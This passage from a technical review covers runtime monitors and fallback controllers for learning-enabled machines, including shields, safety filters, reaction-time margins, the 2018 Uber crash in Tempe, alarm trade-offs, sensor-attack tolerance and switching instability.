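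With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet. Black-Box Simplex, set to a minimum of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe and kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,600 feet apart and changed their direct routes much less. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone led to a collision. Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart, and they formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

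A margin of half a foot is possible because the monitor predicts the flights with the same equations that simulate them. The results therefore test the design's logic but not its tolerance of model error. Speed may also be a problem, because the team's simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If one processor simulated all 15, it could check only about seven seconds of flight in each two-second cycle.

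### Shields, filters and barrier functions

Several related methods use the same induction but obtain the plan differently. In Bastani's model predictive shielding, the plan comes from a fixed backup policy instead of a stored list of commands. The monitor simulates one step of the learned policy, then up to N steps of the backup policy. It accepts the learned action if the backup policy safely reaches a state where it can hold the system. If the check fails, the backup policy takes over from the current state, which passed the same check one cycle earlier.

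Bastani divides the backup policy into a part that brings the machine to rest and a part that keeps it there. Reinforcement learning can train the first part, because the monitor checks the result. He tested the method in simulation on a cart that had to move right while balancing a pole. He trained the learned policy on runs of 200 steps, and it was safe at that length even without a shield. On runs of 1,000 steps, it was almost never safe by itself but always safe with the shield. A shield that could only hold the pole steady, and could not recover from a wider range of states, was equally safe but barely let the cart move.

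A predictive safety filter searches for a plan instead of testing a given one. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, have an optimiser choose commands u₀, u₁, … that

minimise ‖u₀ − u_L‖, subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) and x_N ∈ S,

where u_L is the command that the learning program proposes, f is the model of the machine, and S is a set of states that a known controller can hold. Every planned state and command must also stay within its limits. If the proposed command is the start of some safe plan, the optimiser returns it unchanged. Otherwise it returns the nearest command that does start one. If it finds no plan of N steps, it looks for one of N − 1 steps, and the rest of the previous plan is always a solution. Because the optimiser can combine commands freely, it can find escapes that a single fixed fallback would miss, but it has to solve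 a harder problem in every cycle.

Backup control barrier functions adjust commands gradually as danger approaches. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, simulate the fallback for a time T from the present state x and define the margin

h(x) = min { c(φ(x, t)) for all t from 0 to T, s(φ(x, T)) }.

Here φ(x, t) is the state after the fallback has run for time t, c measures how far that state is from breaking a rule, and s is zero or more inside a small set where the fallback can keep the system forever. The margin is the smallest one along the whole simulated escape. An optimiser then picks the command closest to the proposed one from those that satisfy dh/dt + σ(h) ≥ 0, the same inequality as for barrier certificates. In practice, it applies the inequality at a finite number of points along the escape.

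This problem always has a solution as long as h is not negative, because the fallback's own command solves it. If the machine follows the fallback, the predicted escape stays the same, so no margin along it shrinks. For a vehicle that brakes in a straight line, h is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, which is the rover's margin. Chen and colleagues also compared the method with exact calculations on a grid and concluded that, for many practical problems, a good fallback gives a set close to the largest possible one.

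### An escape plan for failed perception

These methods assume that the monitor has an accurate estimate of the machine's state. A drone that locates obstacles with a camera and a neural network may not have one in unfamiliar weather. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) therefore requires an escape plan that works without the network. The plan must end in a recovery region, a set of states in which the machine can stay safe using only its remaining sensors. For example, a drone that has landed in a field can avoid a mid-air collision without its camera.

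In each cycle the planner computes two plans that share their first command. One pursues the task using the network's estimates. The other, the escape plan, uses only the remaining sensors and must bring the machine to the recovery region within a fixed number of steps, for any wind within the assumed limits and any error in the current estimate up to a chosen bound. If an alarm sounds in the next cycle, the machine carries out the rest of the escape plan it already has.

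The safety proof holds only if the alarm sounds no later than the first estimate whose error exceeds the bound. The alarm uses an anomaly score, which tends to rise when an image looks unlike the training images but has no guaranteed relation to the error. The team calibrates it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives an error rate without assuming a particular distribution of scores. They first run the machine with a supervisor that has access to the true state and record the score at the first excessive error in each run. Because each run supplies only one score, the scores are independent, unlike scores from successive images.

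Suppose the team has 99 such scores and sets the risk at 5 per cent. The alarm sounds whenever a new score exceeds the fifth lowest of the 99. The theorem limits the chance of missing a fault to 5 per cent plus 1/(99 + 1), or 6 per cent, if the new conditions are like those of the calibration runs.

In one simulation, a drone with a perfect alarm had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. It slowed down while it could still land on the near side, and it crossed only after finding a plan to land on the far side. A comparison drone looked for a landing plan only after its vision had failed, and it came down on the road.

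The team tested the alarm in X-Plane 11, a flight simulator with realistic images. An aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line as it taxied down a runway. Its network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but in the tests the weather could turn bad during a run. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The team calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. The rate of missed faults stayed within the theorem's limit at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms even with the limit at 5 per cent. With the limit at 10 per cent, no aircraft left the runway. Without the fallback, more than 80 per cent of the aircraft that stopped would have left the runway.

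The guarantee weakens if conditions in use differ from those in the calibration runs, and Sinha and colleagues cannot put a tight limit on how much it weakens. Their design also has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm.

### Attacks on the premises

The induction requires the system to have a safe plan at the start. Bastani assumes that the machine starts in a state that the backup policy can hold, while Wabersich and Zeilinger assume that their first optimisation problem has a solution. A safe first plan is easy to arrange for a machine that starts at rest. For the twelve robots, it was not to accelerate. It is harder if a monitor restarts in mid-flight and has lost its stored plan, because it must find a new one before anything goes wrong.

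Model error is a more serious threat, especially for a stored list of commands, which does not correct errors as they arise. When Mehmood and colleagues added sensor errors to the seven-robot test, the range of possible positions widened with every step of the plan, though their monitor could still calculate these ranges in about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop. They answer the general objection about model error by pointing out that verification before deployment also needs an accurate model. Their design removes the need to verify the fallback, but it still needs a good model. The delivery robot that strayed 11 metres from its path would have been no safer if its monitor had run the same faulty equations online.

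To allow for model error, Wabersich and Zeilinger plan with limits tighter than the real ones and tighten them further with each step into the future. In their test, a program learned to swing a pendulum upright without overshooting by more than 5 degrees. It succeeded after eight attempts, about 30 seconds in all, without breaking a limit. By the end of each 20-step plan, the limits on the pendulum were 38 per cent tighter than the real ones, according to the paper's formula. They prove that for any amount of tightening, a small enough model error is harmless. Engineers still have to find out whether their own model is accurate enough, and Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest doing so by repeated simulation.

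*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) handles random disturbances by simulating the backup controller many times and drawing a box around the simulated states at each step. The monitor accepts an action only if all the boxes are safe. The shield kept every run safe in tests on a cart with a pole and on moving particles, but the chance of reaching the goal fell by about 20 percentage points in the hardest task.

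The theoretical guarantee for the boxes is much weaker than these results. With the team's 1,500 simulations and a machine with four state variables, their formula guarantees, with 99 per cent confidence, only that each box contains about 84 per cent of possible outcomes. To save time, Li and Bastani reused boxes computed from a single starting state. They acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee and that the method is still too slow for production systems. Their theorem also does not cover an unlimited period, since a large enough disturbance can occur at any step. At ten steps a second, even a one-in-a-million chance of failure per step adds up to about 3.5 per cent per hour. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but problematic for driverless cars, where the dangerous events are often the rare ones.

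Three papers from 2026 continue the work on model error. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* uses a running estimate of the machine's unknown parameters, and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* allows for errors in the estimated state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* combines a shield with a learned model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.

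Other agents can also invalidate a plan. In the F-16 test, one system commanded all 15 aircraft, so none of them could do anything unexpected. A sixteenth aircraft outside its control could fly into the path of a stored plan, even if the monitor had checked that plan correctly. Mehmood and colleagues mention a remedy from research on driverless cars, in which the car plans its route around what other drivers will probably do but keeps a backup plan that is safe even if they make emergency manoeuvres. The guarantee still depends on some limit on what other agents may do, and Hsu and colleagues include the behaviour of nearby agents in the operating conditions that engineers must state. If engineers allow for more kinds of behaviour, fewer plans pass the check and the fallback takes over more often.

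Finally, the optimiser may return no plan. If it has merely run out of time, the machine can follow the stored plan. But an unexpectedly strong gust can push the machine into a state from which no plan satisfies all the limits, and the stored plan may fail too, because it was made for a different state. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) write in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even a small error in the design assumptions can leave their own filter without a safe command when one is most needed.

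They add a second optimisation problem, which always has a solution because it permits violations of the limits and makes them as small as possible. This alone does not ensure that the machine returns to a state with a safe plan, so they also tighten the limits along the plan and add a barrier function for its last state. They prove that the smallest achievable violation then shrinks from cycle to cycle, which brings the machine back towards the states where the original filter works. The proof covers a larger set of starting states than the original filter does, but it assumes that the machine follows the model during the recovery. The machine can also break its limits on the way back, which may be acceptable for a speed limit but not for the distance to a wall.

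## Whether danger is noticed and the switch made in time

Safety proofs for fallback designs usually assume that the monitor can read the machine's present state and change the command at once. In a real machine, the main controller stays in charge during the reaction time and may make the danger worse. The monitor's estimate of the state can also be wrong, because its sensors are noisy or someone has tampered with them.

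### What the reaction time consists of

The reaction time begins with sensing. Sensors measure at intervals, so a danger that arises just after one measurement goes undetected until the next. Software must then estimate the machine's state from the measurements, and the monitor must decide whether to intervene. If it does, the system must hand control to the fallback, and the brakes or motors must respond. If the fallback is a person, such as a remote employee, the reaction time also includes how long that person takes to reply.

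Estimation can add a hidden delay, because software often needs several measurements to work out one state. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) analyses an estimator that reads L successive samples and recovers the state as it was at the first of them, L − 1 steps earlier. In a simulated attack on a mobile phone network, a monitor that projected this old state forward to the present switched at step 13 and kept the network safe. The same monitor without the projection switched at step 18, two steps after the network had left the safe set.

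The time for deciding is limited because other tasks share the control cycle. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a review of AI control in mobile networks, gives the budget as

T_decision + T_assurance + T_enforcement ≤ T_control.

The main controller's decision, the monitor's check and the delivery of the resulting command must all fit into one control period. If the period is 10 milliseconds, the main controller needs 6 and delivery needs 3, the monitor has 1 millisecond. Engineers have to use the worst-case time for each step, which can be much longer than the average. The monitor on Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot took 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13 in the worst case.

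*Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) breaks down the delay in a system where AI agents adjust how a mobile base station shares out its capacity, and an arbiter settles conflicts between them. The agents act every 5 seconds, and collecting measurements takes about 1 second. Delivering a new setting to the base station took a median of 0.26 seconds in 750 trials, and 0.34 seconds at worst. The researchers put the total at about 7 seconds. The arbiter's computing time is negligible, so a faster arbiter would hardly help. The researchers therefore call delivery the bottleneck, but on their figures most of the delay comes from the wait between decisions.

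### How early the switch must begin

Let T be the longest possible reaction time. By the time the fallback acts, the machine may be in any state that the main controller and outside disturbances can drive it to within T. The monitor can safely leave the main controller in charge only if all of those states are recoverable. The trigger, the boundary at which the monitor orders the switch, must therefore lie inside the edge of the recoverable set by at least the farthest the machine can drift during T.

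Working out every reachable state takes a lot of computation, so engineers often use a bound on the rate of change instead. Let h be a margin that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero on its edge. If h cannot fall faster than L per second while the main controller is in charge, then

h(t + T) ≥ h(t) − LT.

If the monitor orders the switch while h is still greater than LT, the fallback takes over in a recoverable state. Mehmood and colleagues apply this rule to a single control period in their distributed Simplex design. They multiply the length of the period by the fastest rate at which h can fall from the present state under any permitted command. The fallback takes over if h is smaller than the result.

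Any delay before braking increases the distance the rover needs to stop. On dry ground, it can stop from 4 metres per second in 4 metres if braking begins at once. If the reaction time is 0.5 seconds and the main controller accelerates at 2 metres per second each second throughout, the rover covers 2.25 metres before the brakes act and reaches 5 metres per second, from which it needs another 6.25 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore order the switch when 8.5 metres remain, instead of 4.

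In general, if c is the greatest acceleration that the main controller can command and a is the braking deceleration, the trigger distance is

vT + cT²/2 + (v + cT)²/(2a).

With a reaction time of 1 second, the distance the rover needs rises to 14 metres. Engineers can shorten this distance by speeding up the monitor or by limiting the main controller. If the main controller is not allowed to accelerate near obstacles, the rover needs only 6 metres with a half-second delay.

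The bound L on the rate of change must hold for the whole reaction time. For the rover, h is again the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance. Under full acceleration, h falls at 8 metres per second when the rover is moving at 4 metres per second, and at 10 when it has reached 5. With L = 10, the rule gives a trigger distance of 9 metres, which is safe and only half a metre more than necessary. With L = 8, the rate at the start, it gives 8 metres. The rover would then start braking 5.75 metres from the obstacle and hit it at about 1.4 metres per second. Using the starting rate does much less harm in a fast control loop. With a control period of 0.1 seconds, it makes the trigger distance only 2 centimetres too short.

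Some designers express the margin in seconds. In *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026), the monitor estimates the time left before the current safety certificate expires and switches to the fallback when that time is no longer than one sampling interval. This makes delays easy to compare with the margin, but engineers must still verify before deployment that the fallback can handle every state in which so little time is left.

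### Shields that see the past

In reinforcement learning, engineers can design the shield to account for the delay. The usual method models safety as a game in which the agent and its environment take turns, and the agent loses if it reaches an unsafe state. An algorithm computes, for every state, which actions leave the agent able to avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does, and the shield permits only those.

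*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) extended this game to a shield that receives the state only after a delay of up to δ steps. The shield has an old state and the δ actions the agent has chosen since then, but no information about what the environment has done, so it must account for every state the environment could have brought about. If a car's latest observation of a pedestrian is half a second old, the car must act safely for every position the pedestrian could have reached by now.

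The number of cases can grow exponentially with the delay. To limit this, the team's program solves the game for no delay, then for one step, then for two, and so on, discarding every state already lost at a shorter delay, since a longer delay cannot make a lost state safe. The same calculation gives each state a controllability value, the longest delay at which the agent can still stay safe from there.

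The team tested the shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, with a driving program they had made more reckless. The delay ranged from zero to three steps of half a second each. At an intersection, the shield had to prevent a collision however the other car behaved, and it did so in every scenario tested. With longer delays, it braked earlier and switched on and off more often, because it prepared for worst cases that then did not happen.

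In a second scenario, pedestrians could step towards the car. The shield sometimes reached a state in which its model permitted no action, because the model divides positions and speeds into coarse steps. The car still never broke the safety rule, but the proof does not cover those moments, and the result may be partly due to the model's deliberately weak brakes and strong acceleration.

In a simpler test of how delay affects performance, a robot collected treasures on a grid while a child chased it, and the shield kept the two apart. As the delay rose from zero to three steps, the robot had to keep further away from the child's last known position. Its average score over 2,000 steps fell from 42.5 to 26.8 treasures, and the number of interventions rose from 91 to 122. The guarantee also holds only if the delay stays within an assumed limit, so engineers who want to be sure of it must choose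 a high limit and accept the lower score.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving division was testing the car with one human operator on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

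The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. After each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it predicted that she would be fully in the car's lane and identified an emergency.

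The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. During the pause, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. But the software didn't warn the operator when the pause began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, along with a plan to slow down gradually. The operator had been looking down, towards a phone that was streaming a television show, until about a second before impact. She took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

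The pause was only part of the delay. Uber had capped the software's braking at 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up. The software recognised an emergency only when preventing a collision required more than these limits allowed. By then, the car was outside the recoverable set, meaning the software's own braking could no longer prevent the collision. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if the danger had eased enough for the permitted braking to prevent a collision, not merely to make one less severe.

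The recorded speeds suggest that, within Uber's limits, the car had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact to stop in time. The software therefore had more than three seconds after the first detection in which a correct prediction would have been enough. When it recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force instantly. A delay of another tenth of a second would have used up that margin, although slowing the car without stopping it might still have given Herzberg time to get clear.

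The Volvo that hit Herzberg had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, but Uber's software switched it off whenever the software was driving. The two companies feared that their radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path across the road, with its own system switched on. The system would have begun to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the simulations, this slowed the car enough for her to get out of its way. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

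Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

### Missed and false alarms

Uber's pause was meant to reduce false alarms, in which a monitor reports danger when there is none. With a given sensor, adjusting the monitor's trigger threshold to reduce false alarms causes more missed alarms, in which the monitor fails to report real danger, and vice versa.

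Suppose the rover must switch by 8.5 metres, and its distance sensor has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The table gives the chance that a single reading causes a missed alarm at a true distance of 8.5 metres and a false alarm at 10 metres.

| The monitor switches if the reading is below | Missed alarm at 8.5 m | False alarm at 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 m | 15.9% | 2.3% |
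| 9.5 m | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 10.0 m | 0.1% | 50% |

A better sensor reduces both false and missed alarms. If the standard deviation were 0.25 metres, a trigger at 9.25 metres would keep both rates at about 0.1 per cent. Waiting for a second low reading is cheaper. If the errors in successive readings are independent, waiting cuts false alarms from 15.9 to 2.5 per cent with the original sensor and the trigger at 9.5 metres. But it raises missed alarms to 4.5 per cent and adds a cycle to the reaction time.

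False alarms can greatly outnumber real ones because danger is rare. If the rover takes 10,000 readings at 10 metres and ten at 8.5 metres, a trigger at 9.5 metres produces about 1,590 false alarms and ten real ones. An operator would soon be tempted to ignore the monitor or switch it off.

The right balance between missed dangers and needless stops depends on how bad each is and on what the fallback can still do. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, and stopping would prevent it, then stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crash exceeds about one in a thousand. *RESCUE* (2026) applies this reasoning to robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into movements. It judges each monitor together with the intervention that follows, and counts an alarm as useful only if an effective intervention is still possible and worth making. All 262 failures in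 its simulations were tasks that ran out of time, so the tests do not cover physical damage from a late alarm.

A monitor that looks further ahead raises alarms earlier but can raise more false ones. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a monitor reacted too late when it looked only one or two steps ahead. On runs without faults, the monitor wrongly rejected 1 per cent of actions when looking one step ahead, 8 per cent at four steps and 11 per cent at six, but only 2 per cent at eight. The researchers recommend four steps as the best compromise. Their success rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests as few as six runs per setting, so the drop at eight steps may be due to chance.

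### Estimating risk from incomplete readings

Often a single sensor reading is not enough to determine whether a machine is in danger. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) gives the example of a car that may be on dry road, on ice or off the road. Its sensor reports "dry" or "icy" and cannot distinguish ice from being off the road. The monitor therefore uses the sequence of readings to calculate the probability that the car has left the road. This probability is 1/10 after one dry and one icy reading, and rises to 13/22 (about 59 per cent) after a second icy reading.

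They define a missed alarm as a sequence whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold without the monitor sounding, and a false alarm as a sequence whose risk is below the threshold when the monitor sounds. If the threshold is 25 per cent, a monitor that sounds after two icy readings in a row makes no errors by this definition on sequences of up to three readings. Even so, the car is still on the road in 9 of the 22 cases where the alarm sounds, and it has already left the road in one in ten of the cases where the monitor stays silent after a single icy reading.

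Van der Maas and Junges also prove that checking whether a monitor is correct is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their program still verified some monitors for 10²² possible sequences.

These calculations need a model of how the machine and its sensors behave. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) considers an aircraft that is about to land while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. The error rates of the aircraft's cameras are known, but nobody can assign a probability to what the vehicle's driver will do. The monitor therefore calculates the risk for the most dangerous behaviour consistent with the readings. The memory needed to track all the possibilities directly can grow exponentially with the number of readings, so the paper also gives a method whose computing time grows only polynomially.

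When the probabilities are uncertain, a monitor can work with ranges. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn a range for each probability from recorded runs. Their monitor reports the highest risk that any model within those ranges would give. They prove that, if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, this risk is never lower than what an ideal monitor would report from the same readings. This caution reduces missed alarms but causes more false ones. More data narrows the ranges and reduces these extra false alarms.

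### Auditing a learned certificate

A monitor may also rely on a barrier certificate learned from data, but the certificate may be wrong. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) test such certificates while the machine runs. Their certificate is a function B that scores risk. If B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next, the chance that the machine ever becomes unsafe is at most the value of B at the start.

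The test works like a series of bets against the certificate. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and after each step multiplies it by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in B and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the change is measured. If B does not rise on average, the bets do not make money on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent, the monitor sounds the alarm when the stake reaches 20.

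The limit on false alarms holds however often the monitor checks the stake during a run, whereas repeated checking would raise the false-alarm rate of an ordinary statistical test. But the evidence takes time to build up. If each step multiplied the stake by 1.1, the alarm would sound after 32 steps, or 3.2 seconds at ten steps per second, and that delay is part of the reaction time. Cao and colleagues can lower the alarm boundary early in a run to detect problems sooner, but this weakens the limit on false alarms.

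Their guarantee limits false alarms but not missed ones, whereas the calibrated alarm for failed perception in fallback-safe control limits missed faults. Their monitor's alarm means that the certificate no longer fits the machine's behaviour, not that a crash is near. This mismatch can arise while the machine is still well inside the safe set, or become apparent only after it has left. In a test on a robot controlled by a learned model, combining the monitor with a predefined intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs. The computation took only 0.43 milliseconds per step.

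### Deliberately corrupted measurements

Engineers can measure the rate of random sensor errors and use it to calculate a limit on the risk. They can also reduce these errors by averaging. If the rover's sensor has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the mean of 25 independent readings has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. An attacker who controls the sensor can add the same error to every reading, which averaging does not remove, and past error rates do not predict what the attacker will do next.

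Al-Eryani studies this problem in mobile phone networks, where a learned controller may soon balance the load between neighbouring cells, the areas served by individual base stations. Some of the monitor's measurements come from users' phones, and an attacker can easily influence these measurements. Others come from counters inside the base station, which a phone cannot falsify. Al-Eryani asks how many corrupted measurement channels the monitor can tolerate.

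Suppose a rover has two distance sensors, one of which an attacker may control, and they read 5 metres and 10 metres. No calculation can determine which is right, so the monitor has to brake, perhaps needlessly, or risk a crash. With three sensors, the two uncorrupted ones agree, so the monitor can disregard the third. To tolerate one corrupted sensor, the rover needs enough sensors that it could lose any two and still know the distance. In general, to tolerate q corrupted channels, a system must be able to lose any 2q channels and still determine whatever safety depends on.

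The exact theorem concerns a linear system,

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ, yₖ = Cxₖ + aₖ.

Here xₖ is the state at step k, uₖ the command, wₖ a limited disturbance and yₖ the list of measurements. The attacker adds aₖ, which can take any value but affects at most q channels. A matrix H picks out the quantities that matter for safety, and the system is safe as long as no entry of Hx exceeds a fixed limit in size. The condition is that for every set of 2q channels, once those channels are removed from C to leave a smaller matrix C′,

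if C′Aᵏz = 0 for all k ≥ 0, then Hz = 0.

The condition means that any state change z that is invisible on the other channels must not affect safety. By the theorem, a monitor that switches only after Hx has left the trigger set can guarantee safety against every attack on q channels if and only if this condition holds.

The condition is sufficient because the monitor gets the same answer whichever of the states that could explain the measurements is the true one. Any two such states each explain the measurements with errors in at most q channels, so their error-free measurements would be the same on all but at most 2q channels. By the condition, the difference between the two states therefore does not affect Hx.

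If the condition fails, some dangerous change z shows up on only 2q channels. The attacker controls half of these and cancels the change there. The other half still shows the change, but the monitor would get the same readings if the system were safe and an attacker had corrupted that other half. Because the monitor may not interrupt a system that is still within the trigger set, it leaves the main controller in charge in both cases.

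The theorem assumes that the measurements contain no random noise, that the switch is immediate and that the attacker always corrupts the same channels. The proof that the condition is necessary also assumes that the main controller, which the attacker can influence, can push the system in the hidden direction. In a simulated ring of six cells, this assumption failed when the controller had only one or two actuators. Noise does not help a system that fails the condition, because the safe and unsafe cases still produce identical readings, but it does weaken the guarantee for a system that meets the condition.

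Al-Eryani's figures for tolerable corruption come from the same six-cell ring, with six channels from phones and two trusted counters. If safety depends on the load in every cell, the monitor can tolerate one corrupted channel. If only one particular cell matters, it can tolerate two, and if only the total load matters, three. With a third trusted counter, the trusted counters alone can determine the whole state, so the monitor can tolerate corruption in all six phone channels. These numbers apply to one small network, and Al-Eryani's claim is about the mechanism behind them rather than the numbers themselves.

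Calculated tolerances are also sensitive to errors in the model. When Al-Eryani estimated the matrices from 400 samples, with an error of 0.14 per cent in A, the calculated tolerance rose from one channel to three, although the real network was no safer. The error had made some hidden changes appear on other channels in the calculation, but too faintly for a real monitor to detect. Engineers therefore need to require a minimum signal strength. When this was done, the estimated model gave the correct tolerance of one channel.

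A monitor can protect the system even when the condition fails if it is allowed to switch early. It checks every state that could explain the measurements and switches to the fallback if any of them lies beyond the trigger. Without noise, this monitor never misses a real danger. In the simulated attack described earlier, it switched at step 13. A monitor that relied on a single explanation, chosen by the attacker, never switched in 30 steps, while the load rose to almost 53 times the limit. An ordinary least-squares estimate was less accurate than the first method but still led to a switch in time, at step 14, so the attack does not defeat every simple monitor. However, an attacker who can move the system as far as the trigger can make the cautious monitor switch to the fallback at will.

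The attacker in these simulations knew the matrices exactly. With a 1 per cent error in the attacker's model, traces of the attack appeared on uncompromised channels and revealed it in 92 per cent of trials, compared with 76 per cent for a 0.5 per cent error.

An attacker with enough phones can overload a cell without falsifying anything, since the traffic is real and the monitor measures it correctly. In Al-Eryani's simulation of such an attack, the monitor switched to the fallback each time it should have. The fallback kept the network safe when the attacker added two sessions per control period, but it was too weak to bring the load back down when the attacker added five.

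## Harm caused by switching and by switching back

A switch to the fallback can cause harm even when it comes in time. The jump from one controller's command to the other's can jolt the machine. Repeated switching can make the machine unstable, even if each controller alone would keep it stable. If the main controller regains control too early, it may drive the machine back into the same danger.

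### The jolt at the handover

Suppose the rover is accelerating at 2 m/s² under its main controller when the fallback takes over and brakes just as hard. The commanded acceleration changes by 4 m/s² within one control cycle. On a real rover, this may shift the load or make the wheels slip, effects that the simple braking equations leave out. Switching between two fallbacks can also go wrong. Jäger and colleagues let their delivery robot switch to its faster fallback in mid-recovery only when it was already heading back towards its path. In simulation, this rule reduced the largest deviation by only 1 centimetre, and the real robot still exceeded its 1-metre limit during such switches.

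A controller that has been idle may also give poor commands at first. In *Dynamic Simplex*, Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) studied a simulated car with a neural network as its main controller and a slower autopilot as its fallback. Both use PID controllers, a common type that adds up past errors, so an out-of-date sum can produce a wrong first command. To save computation, the team runs only one controller at a time, except before a handover, when the idle controller warms up in shadow mode, receiving measurements while its commands have no effect. The warm-up smooths the handover but adds to the reaction time. Running both controllers all the time avoids this delay.

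The network may also be driving faster than the autopilot can handle, so the switching routine first slows the car down. In a strict Simplex design this problem should not arise, because the monitor would not let the car reach a speed from which the fallback cannot recover.

Blending avoids the jump altogether. The machine receives the command

u = (1 − w) u_main + w u_fallback,

where the weight w rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as danger nears. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) treats the ordinary Simplex architecture as the special case in which the weights jump between 0 and 1.

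Blending the main controller's command with the fallback's may produce a command that matches neither controller's plan. If a car is heading for a tree, the main controller may steer left and the fallback right. Either would miss the tree, but an equal blend drives the car straight into it. Jäger and colleagues warn that commands can cancel in this way, and that blending can create new resting points, where the machine gets stuck because the two commands balance.

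The blend can be as safe as a hard switch if the fallback has full weight by the time the machine reaches the edge of the recoverable set. But the fallback must then start to affect commands earlier, in states where a hard switch would still leave the main controller in full control. This may be why the blending method in Berrueta and colleagues' simulated drone race was safe but slower than the switch. Backup control barrier functions, which also adjust commands gradually, avoid the cancellation problem by checking the combined command against the predicted escape. However, near the boundary, small fluctuations can turn these filters' safety constraint on and off many times a second, which wears out motors.

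### Two stable controllers that are unstable together

A well-known example by the control theorist Michael Branicky shows how switching can destabilise a machine. Let x and y be the machine's deviations from its resting point. Under controller A they change at the rates

dx/dt = −x + 10y, dy/dt = −100x − y,

and under controller B at the rates

dx/dt = −x + 100y, dy/dt = −10x − y.

Under either controller alone, the state spirals in to zero and completes a turn every 0.2 seconds. But A's spiral is about three times as long in the y direction as in the x, while B's is longer in the x direction.

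If the system starts at x = 1, y = 0 and A runs for a quarter of a turn, about 0.05 seconds, the state moves to x = 0, y = −3.0. A quarter turn under B then brings it to x = −9.1, y = 0, and after two more quarter turns, x is 82. The deviation grows because each controller carries the state from the narrow part of its spiral to the wide part, and the other takes over just before the state would have come back in. If B goes first, every quarter turn shrinks the deviation to about 30 per cent of its previous size, so the outcome depends entirely on the timing.

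The problem goes away if each controller must stay in charge for a long enough minimum time, called the dwell time. In this example, the distance from rest after t seconds under either controller is at most √10 e^(−t) times the starting distance. If each controller stays in charge for longer than ln √10, or 1.15 seconds, the distance is smaller at every switch than at the one before. In general, if the distance is at most k e^(−at) times the starting distance, the dwell time must exceed (ln k)/a. The figure of 1.15 seconds is close to the shortest that works here, because switching every 1.14 seconds can still make the distance grow by about 1 per cent each time.

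Engineers don't need a dwell time if both controllers always reduce the same energy-like function. Here A always reduces 10x² + y² and B always reduces x² + 10y², but neither always reduces the other's function.

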